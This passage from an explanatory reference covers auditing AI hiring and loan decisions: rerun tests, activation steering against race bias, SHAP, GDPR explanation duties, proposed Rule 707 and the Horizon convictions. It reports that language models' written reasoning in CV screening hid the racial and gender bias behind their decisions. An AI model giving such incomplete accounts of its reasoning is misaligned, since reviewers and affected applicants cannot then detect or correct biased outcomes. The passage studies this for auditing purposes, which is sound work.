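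The employer can reduce the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always choose the most likely token. Young did this to make the hint experiment easier to reproduce, although small differences in how servers do the calculations can still change an output. An investigator should use the same setting as the employer. If the model answers with a bare yes or no, a temperature of zero would turn a 62% chance of yes into a certain yes and a 48% chance into a certain no. It would also hide the difference between 62% and 55%, since both would become yes. Some providers disclose token probabilities, which the investigator can compare directly with very few runs.

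All 200 runs in the example use one CV and one pair of names, so they measure how the system treats this applicant. That may be all the applicant needs, but a regulator who suspects a general pattern has to test many CVs. The regulator should also use several names for each group, because a name can suggest age or social class as well as race.

### Wording and withdrawn versions

Karvonen and Marks's table of gaps shows why a rerun has to use the employer's exact prompt. An investigator who left out the company description, or asked for reasoning when the employer had asked for only a yes or no, could have found no bias in a biased system. The gap also varied with the wording of the anti-discrimination instruction and reached 15 points in some combinations.

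The wording of the job advertisement can also affect a model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested several downloadable models with differently worded advertisements. Inclusive language led some models to favour non-White applicants over White ones, while coded language about "cultural fit" led to the opposite bias. The average bias across both kinds of advertisement could be near zero even though neither group of applicants got fair treatment.

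*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the design of an audit can affect its results about as much as demographic bias does. A company under investigation can therefore easily answer any unwelcome test by saying that another prompt would have given another result. This argument has force when the company is defending a model in general, but much less when the investigator used the prompt, settings and advertisement behind the disputed decision, because those are the conditions the applicant faced.

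The model itself may no longer be available, because many employers pay to use a developer's language model rather than run one on their own computers, and the developer can update or withdraw it. Testing the successor is a poor substitute, since two versions from the same developer can react very differently to the same instruction. When Karvonen and Marks added the instruction to accept only the top 10%, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly every applicant, which made it useless for measuring a gap, so they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that part of the experiment.

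An employer can avoid the problem by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy, or by getting the developer to promise access to old versions for as long as applicants can complain. If it can do neither, it can run the tests while the version is still in use and save every output. For a language model, the minimum record drawn from the Tempe crash should therefore include the full prompt, the temperature, the exact version and the reasoning text.

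*Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (Sachan, Miller and Nguyen, 2025) proposes a way to protect such records from later changes. The organisation computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each file of prompts, responses and human decisions, and stores it on a blockchain, where it is hard to alter. If someone later edits the file, its hash will no longer match the stored one. This would expose the tampering, but it would not show that the file was complete or truthful when the organisation made it.

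### Attribution over words

SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients also work on text, and can assign each word in a CV a share of the probability of a yes. This might point an investigator to a first name or a women's sports club that they would not have thought to change.

Such scores can be unstable. Sachan and colleagues recommend replacing words in the text with synonyms and checking whether the scores stay roughly the same. Scores can also mislead when the text repeats information. A CV may indicate the applicant's sex through the name, a pronoun and a club membership. Deleting any one of these leaves the other two, so each may appear unimportant although together they change the decision. If the model writes out its reasoning before deciding, part of the CV's influence passes through that reasoning, which can differ on every run.

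SHAP and integrated gradients assign each input a share of the model's output. Even though these shares add up exactly, they don't explain the whole decision. For example, a share of 0.03 for the word "nurse" doesn't show whether the model treated it as a sign of experience or of sex.

### Tracing features inside the model

Looking inside the model can help answer that question. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these activations, and that shifting the activations along that direction makes the concept more or less present.

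Karvonen and Marks looked for the directions that correspond to race and sex. They ran a model on texts about Black and White people, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages, after rescaling, as the direction u. During later decisions they altered each activation v as follows:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the Black group averages 3 on this measure and the White group 1, the midpoint is 2. The formula sets this measure to 2 for every applicant and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It was applied in the same way for race and sex, at every token and in every layer.

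This change reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. The racial gap in Mistral Small 24B had been 11 points. The change lowered two of the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by less than half a point, and a third model's score by 3.7 points.

In the test most useful to an investigator, the researchers removed names from the CVs and added membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black institutions. A rerun test alone can't show whether the models responded to race or to something else about these colleges, such as their prestige. But neutralising the race direction, which the researchers had found using entirely different texts, removed most of the gap. This is good evidence that the models had inferred the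 applicants' race and used it.

The method accounts for most of a gap between groups, but that gap is only a small part of any one decision. In the example with 62 and 48 approvals, it might explain the 14-point difference, but not why the model approves this CV about half the time instead of always or never. It finds only concepts that researchers think to look for, and Karvonen and Marks looked only at race (Black and White) and gender (male and female). It also requires access to the model's activations, so they could not apply it to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. The companies that develop those models could apply it, and a regulator could ask them to.

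### The Dutch regulator's doubts

The Dutch regulator, the AP, drafted its guidance on explanations partly because employers are building language models into workplace software, according to its notice for CPDP. The AP thinks no current technique can adequately explain certain opaque models, which often have many inputs whose effects do not follow a steady pattern, according to PPC Land. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) gives large neural networks as an example and concludes that organisations using them for automated decisions are unlikely to meet their duty to explain under the GDPR. A legal commentary on Mondaq interprets the draft as suggesting that lawful automated decisions may be "practically impossible" with an opaque language model.

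The AP argues that a model's own account of its decision does not count as an explanation, because a language model cannot examine its own weights or training. In the AP's example, a model answers 3 when asked for the square root of 9 and then explains that 3 times 3 is 9. That is a good reason to believe the answer, but it does not describe how the model arrived at it. The hint experiments support the AP's conclusion, though they also suggest that written reasoning has some value as a lead. An investigator who finds the applicant's age mentioned in the reasoning knows to change that input first, but can conclude very little if age is not mentioned.

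According to the commentary on Mondaq, the law generally does not require perfect explainability, and companies need not disclose a model's weights or reconstruct every step of its computation. The commentary says a company can still explain which data it used, which policies and model version applied, how it validated the system, and what human review is available. The CJEU also held that a company need not necessarily disclose its algorithm, but it requires the company to tell a particular person how their data led to their result. Most of the items on the commentary's list would be identical for every applicant, so they do not provide that explanation.

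Rerun tests offer a better answer to the AP, because they can show how different data would have changed the result, which the CJEU suggested might be enough. An employer could run a rejected CV a few hundred times with one more year of experience, or with a missing certificate added, and report how the approval rate changed. This would describe the system's actual behaviour without anyone having to understand its weights. But the employer would still choose which changes to report, and "your chance would have risen from 48% to 70%" is an odd reason for a refusal. An applicant could also ask why an employer should leave a borderline case to a random draw.

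A more cautious design would use the language model only to extract facts, such as years of experience and qualifications, and base the decision on a short table of points. The applicant could then check the extracted facts against the CV and add up the points. The model might still extract facts less accurately from some people's CVs than from others', but people can find those errors by reading the CVs. Most employers could probably do routine screening this way, in which case the AP's position would rule out little of practical value.

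An employer could also have a person decide, since the AP's draft concerns decisions without meaningful human involvement. But reviewers who rely on the model's written reasons would struggle to catch a biased decision, because in the CV experiments those reasons never mentioned the bias. The US states of Colorado and Connecticut will be stricter than the GDPR in this respect. Under their rules, which companies must follow from 2027, even genuine human review does not necessarily exempt a system whose output materially influences the decision.

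## Explanations as evidence in court

A rejected job applicant might rerun the employer's model with a different name on the CV and offer the results as evidence. The employer might respond with an explanation from SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the model's output. In a US federal court, the judge decides whether the jury may see either one. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the test for admitting expert testimony, and a proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to software output offered without an expert.

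### The test for expert witnesses

Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges five factors for assessing an expert's method: whether it can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer-reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. Judges weigh these factors flexibly, and a method can pass without satisfying all five. Some state courts still use the older *Frye* test, which considers only general acceptance.

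### The gap that Rule 707 would close

Suppose a bank's data scientist uses a chart to testify that low income was the main reason for refusing a loan. Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, applies, and the applicant's lawyer can cross-examine the data scientist about the method. Rule 702 does not clearly apply if a loan officer presents the same chart and can say only which button produced it (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Jesse Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules.

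Other rules offer weak protection. Under the authentication rules, a party mainly has to show that an item is what the party says it is, and needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. A written certificate can sometimes replace a witness. The hearsay rule probably doesn't help either, because it exists to secure cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software.

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft of Rule 707, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The draft covered machine-generated evidence offered "without an expert witness" that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A court could admit such evidence only if it met the four requirements above. The draft exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and scales.

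Before its May meeting, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published a memorandum with examples of the gap, written by Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to herself and traced it to the home of the defendant, who was accused of embezzling mail. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tested it successfully on a letter to her brother. The appeals court accepted this as enough to authenticate the evidence, but Capra points out that it was enough only because the standard for authentication is low.

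The result in *Gafford* seems reasonable, because anyone can check an AirTag by sending one through the post. A face recognition match is much harder for a layperson to check. In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued the St. Louis police after an erroneous match was largely responsible for his arrest and imprisonment. The match came from a database consisting mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and the officers had no training in the software. The court let the claim about their training proceed. It did not have to decide whether the match could have been shown to a jury, but a prosecutor could easily have offered it through the testimony of one of those officers.

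### The objections

The committee received 59 comments on Rule 707. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The most common complaint was about the phrase "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, objected that the phrase, taken literally, would cover a computer printout. Lawyers for injured people worried about evidence from fetal heart monitors, dashcams and trucking logs, which courts now routinely admit.

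Capra replied that the rule would cover only output equivalent to an expert opinion, so a video that merely records an event would fall outside it. He is right about the text, but the line is hard to draw in practice. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee, for example, that a program that only copies a phone's contents may need no expert, but an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships in those contents should be analyzed differently. The New York City Bar Association proposed a similar distinction between machines that measure and machines that infer.

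The Department of Justice opposed the whole rule in a 13-page letter, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. It argued that existing rules are adequate and that there are only a handful of anecdotal cases. It also warned that a party might need two experts, one to establish that the software is reliable and another to draw conclusions from its output. And because a ruling on a widely used tool could affect many later cases, parties might choose strategically where to contest it.

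The American Civil Liberties Union disagreed that the problem was hypothetical. It described police officers who testify that they used a tool as they were trained to, without knowing how it works. It supported the rule but wanted it to require an expert every time. Other commenters feared that the draft would create a way to admit AI output without an expert. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who first proposed the rule, answered that parties can already do this and that the rule would add a missing check.

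There was also disagreement about whether a test written for people suits software. A witness at a hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected to making judges adapt the vocabulary of human experts to models and algorithms. Capra answers that Rule 702 already governs software when an expert relies on it, so a separate test would subject the same output to different standards depending on who presented it. This is a persuasive argument for a common minimum, but it doesn't mean that judges already know which questions to ask about a model.

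### The redraft and its prospects

After the comments, Capra replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", dropped the exemption for simple instruments, and required the party to give the other side reasonable notice. He offered the committee three versions, which differed mainly in when they required an expert.

| Version | Expert to convince the judge that the output is reliable | Expert at trial |
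|---|---|---|
| One | Always | Not required |
| Two | Ordinarily, but other proof may do in exceptional circumstances | Not required |
| Three | Always | Always |

Members preferred the second. Under its explanatory note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. They should also ask what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If no expert appears before the jury, the judge should consider warning jurors not to assume evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

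The new wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers the output of explanation methods. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A credit model clearly fits this definition. SHAP only calculates how the model's prediction changes with its inputs, so a bank could argue that a SHAP chart is not a product of artificial intelligence. The chart is probably better read as a product of the model, because it is computed from the model's outputs, but the drafters could easily say so in the note.

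The committee decided in May 2026 not to republish the rule and to consult specialists first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. At the consultation in Boston on 15 October, panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, Overley reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). For now, a SHAP chart must satisfy Rule 702 if an expert presents it, but may not have to if a loan officer does.

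### A SHAP explanation under the five factors

The invented loan applicant from the start of this reference scored 35, and approval required 60. SHAP compared this applicant with a well-off one who scored 70, and attributed 17.5 points of the 35-point gap to low income, 15 to high debt and 2.5 to a short address history. Suppose the bank offers these numbers in court to prove that income was the main reason for the refusal.

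An opposing expert with access to the model can easily test the arithmetic by running all eight combinations of the three inputs and recomputing the shares. But the claim that income was the main reason goes beyond the arithmetic. The same expert could show that correcting either the income or the debt alone raises the score to 60, which is enough for the loan. On cross-examination, the bank's expert would have to explain why income was the main reason when the debt made exactly as much difference to the decision.

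When considering peer review, a judge should ask whether the published work on SHAP supports the particular inference that the expert draws. The literature is large, but some of it corrects SHAP's mathematics or proves that the method cannot answer certain questions. For example, a proof that Shapley values divide a total fairly, under stated conditions, does not show that the largest share identifies the reason for a refusal.

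SHAP has no single error rate, because it can be wrong in more than one sense. One kind of error has a known right answer. Software often estimates the shares from a random sample of the orders in which inputs can change, and an expert can compare the estimates with the exact values. In the loan case there are six orders. In three of them, income receives more points than debt, and in the other three it receives fewer:

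| Order in which the inputs change | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, address history | −10 | −20 |
| Income, address history, debt | −10 | −25 |
| Debt, income, address history | −25 | −5 |
| Debt, address history, income | −25 | −5 |
| Address history, income, debt | −10 | −25 |
| Address history, debt, income | −25 | −10 |

Software that drew only one order at random would name debt as the largest factor half the time, although income is the largest by the exact values. The gap between income and debt averages 2.5 points over the six orders, with a standard deviation of about 16. With 100 random draws, the standard error of the average gap is 16/√100, or 1.6 points, and the software would still put debt first about 6% of the time. With 1,000 draws this would almost never happen. A court can require the bank to disclose this error rate, and the bank can reduce it by drawing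 more orders, which takes more computation.

An error rate for the claim that income was the real reason is much harder to measure, because nobody has an independent list of real reasons. An expert could test the method on a simple points table, where the reasons are known, and count its mistakes. But a low error rate there is weak evidence that the method works on a complicated model with hundreds of overlapping inputs. The FinRegLab tests measured accuracy without such a list, but they could not show whether a tool had missed more important inputs.

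The weakest point is that there is no binding standard for choosing the reference applicant. If the reference applicant also has a low income, income's share changes from −17.5 to 0, so two experts could apply SHAP correctly and contradict each other. *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a ruling on patent damages, suggests how a judge might respond. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules memorandum, the expert in that case understood how a software tool scored patents but gave equal values to the factors in the score without justifying the choice, and the court found this unreliable. An expert who can explain Shapley's formula but not the choice of reference is in a similar position. It would help if the bank had fixed its reference before the dispute began.

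Data scientists use SHAP widely, but their use of it to debug models does not establish general acceptance of it for proving why a bank refused somebody. Krishna and colleagues' research also suggests that data scientists have no agreed way to choose between methods when their explanations conflict. A bank could probably show that experts accept SHAP as a way of dividing up a score, but it would find it harder to show that they accept the largest share as proof of the principal reason.

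### What the explanation is supposed to prove

*Daubert* also requires that expert evidence fit the question in dispute, so a judge should ask what a SHAP explanation is offered to prove. It best supports claims about what the model computed. If the explanation uses the right model version, the applicant's actual inputs and a stated reference, the bank can reasonably use it to show how the applicant's score differed from the reference score. Even then, a direct test of the disputed input would usually be better evidence.

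An applicant needs more evidence to prove that a mistake caused a loss. Suppose the bank recorded another person's debt on the applicant's file, and the applicant lost a house because the bank refused the loan. The court would normally ask whether the bank would have approved the loan without the mistake. The −15 does not show this, because a share of that size might or might not be enough to change a decision. Rerunning the system with the correct debt settles the question for the model, which would have given a score of 60. The applicant must still show that no employee would have refused the loan anyway and that the seller would have completed the sale.

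Whether the refusal was discriminatory is partly a legal question. If SHAP attributes −12 points to part-time work, a woman who works part-time learns something useful about the model, but not whether the bank used part-time work as a substitute for sex, treated men with the same hours differently, or had a lawful reason for considering them. An attribution of zero for sex would not rule out discrimination either, because the reference applicants might all be women. The court needs tests that rerun the model, figures for other applicants and evidence of why the bank chose its inputs.

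### When nobody can explain the system

The draft note to Rule 707 says that if nobody can explain how an AI process reached its result, the court should usually find it unreliable. It allows an exception when an expert can describe how the developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that the system has a low error rate.

Legal scholars disagree about how far this exception should go. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argued in 2024 that a court should be able to trace how a system gets from its design to its conclusion. They would require an explanation to represent what the system did, make sense to its recipient, and contain enough detail to justify the result. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney are more willing to accept thorough independent testing instead. They borrow two computer scientists' question of whether people would rather board an untried aircraft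 that comes with a detailed explanation of its safety or one that comes with no explanation but has completed 100 flights.

The comparison with aircraft works when a court needs to know whether an output is accurate, as with a face recognition match. It does not help much in the loan case, where the dispute is about why the bank's model refused this applicant. A validation study could show that the model predicts defaults well, but that would not prove the bank's explanation for the refusal.

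Judges have so far asked fairly practical questions about AI. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert in a dispute over a trust used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to check a damages calculation but could not remember the prompt. The New York court asked Copilot the same question more than once, got a different figure each time, and rejected the calculation as unreliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) cites *Weber* and *State v. Puloka* as rulings that found no general acceptance of evidence produced with AI. *Puloka*, a Washington State case, concerned a video that a defence expert had enhanced with AI. By contrast, in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a federal court admitted an engineer's opinion about a tool because he had used ChatGPT only to confirm a conclusion he had already reached.

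None of the recent rulings that Capra collected in the April 2026 memorandum admits or rejects a SHAP value, any other feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation. Such a ruling may exist, since the memorandum is not a complete survey of the courts. But the lawyers and judges debating Rule 707 had no example in those cases, and the first judge to face a contested SHAP chart may have to reason from cases about patent scores and chatbots.

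### Source code in *State v. Pickett*

A defendant cannot challenge a program's reliability without information about it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court had to decide how much of that information the defence could have. The case arose from a fatal 2017 shooting in Jersey City. Traditional analysis could not determine whose DNA was on items police recovered, so prosecutors turned to TrueAllele, a program from Cybergenetics that analyses mixtures of several people's DNA.

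TrueAllele calculates how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if an unrelated person did, a figure called the likelihood ratio. The defence wanted to examine the source code before a hearing on whether the method was reliable. The developer, Cybergenetics, considered the code a trade secret and offered an inspection under strict conditions, including a liability of $1 million if the code leaked. The company's founder estimated that reading the code's roughly 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years.

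The trial judge refused access, but the appeals court reversed the decision. It ordered disclosure of the code and related records, including test results, bug reports and change logs, under a protective order to keep them confidential. The judges noted that independent reviewers had found faults in other DNA programs after gaining access to their code. They held that the defence needed a real opportunity to find out whether TrueAllele was reliable, but did not themselves find it unreliable.

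Other courts have been less demanding. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court relied partly on validation studies in allowing TrueAllele results, although the defence had not seen the code. Such studies can show that a program usually works, but they may miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples. This is a good reason to prefer the New Jersey approach when someone's liberty depends on one result.

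Source code would reveal less in a case about machine learning. TrueAllele's programmers wrote its statistical method into the code, whereas much of what a trained model does depends on its weights. The journalists in Rotterdam could not calculate scores from the training code alone. A defendant who asked only for source code might therefore receive everything requested and still be unable to rerun the decision.

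### The English presumption and the Horizon convictions

In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The law was once closer to the idea behind Rule 707. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999.

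Around the same time, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded repayment from subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran many of the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases involving Horizon, most of them in private prosecutions by the Post Office.

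The presumption left each subpostmaster to produce some evidence that Horizon had gone wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. A branch manager could say that the takings did not match the screen, but a jury could take this as a thief's excuse. The High Court found in 2019 that the early version of Horizon was not remotely reliable enough to justify the Post Office's confidence in it. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute.

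The presumption was only one of the causes. The Court of Appeal strongly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate faults and disclose what it knew. With proper disclosure, more defendants might have had enough evidence to overcome the presumption. The two problems made each other worse, since a prosecutor who benefits from a presumption has less reason to look for evidence against it.

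Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption, but the consultation did not itself change it. One difficulty it raised, also found in the American debate, is that a rule covering every digital message or photograph would burden thousands of ordinary prosecutions.

Rule 707 would probably not have protected the subpostmasters. Horizon was not an AI system, and the shortfalls it reported were accounting figures, which a person could have given in evidence without being an expert. A reform limited to AI would exclude software like Horizon, which was behind one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice. In such cases, it would be more useful to require the party relying on a disputed record to disclose known faults and error logs, a duty that could apply however the software works.

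### SHAP in the forensic laboratory

Forensic scientists have begun to use explanation methods. *Explainable artificial intelligence in forensics* (Veldhuis, Ariëns and colleagues, 2022) applies them to a model that estimates how many people contributed to a DNA sample, a number that affects later calculations about whether a suspect's DNA is present. The paper combines SHAP values and counterfactual explanations in one picture, so that an analyst can see both what led to an estimate of three contributors and what would have made it two or four.

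Ordinary counterfactual methods did not suit this task because the measurements in a DNA profile depend on one another, and changing them separately can produce a profile that no real sample could have. The researchers developed a method that keeps the combinations realistic, and it did better than existing methods on the researchers' own measures. Analysts who tried the visual explanation liked it. These results are encouraging for laboratory work, but they do not give a court an error rate for the explanations.

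SHAP can also show why a security system classified network traffic as an attack. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a standard research dataset of network connections. The paper explains individual classifications and the general patterns that the models associated with each type of attack, and compares the explanations from two kinds of classifier. The attacks in the dataset were already labelled, whereas an investigator in a real case has to establish from seized logs whether there was an attack at all.

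That investigator also needs a chain of custody, a record of who collected the evidence, who had access to it and what they did to it. In an article in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules memorandum, Rewald and Simon propose an "explainable-enough" standard for AI, under which investigators would keep an audit trail of their tools and make the method as reproducible as is technically possible. In a comment on Rule 707, the lawyer Joseph Zaki suggested tamper-evident records that identify the model version and the conditions in which it ran. For a SHAP chart, the record should also include the reference data, the explanation software's version and settings, and the seed, the number that fixes its random draws. Without these, an opposing expert who gets a different chart cannot tell whether the cause is an error or a different sample.

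Keeping the complete original log may not be enough. Intrusion detectors often work from summaries of the traffic, such as how many connections a computer made in the past two seconds. Suppose a computer made 200 connections, but the software that converts the log into summaries lost half of them and gave the model the number 100. The original log would be intact, and SHAP could accurately explain the model's response to 100, but the explanation would rest on a false number. The investigator should therefore also keep the converted data and the conversion software, so that the other side can repeat the conversion.
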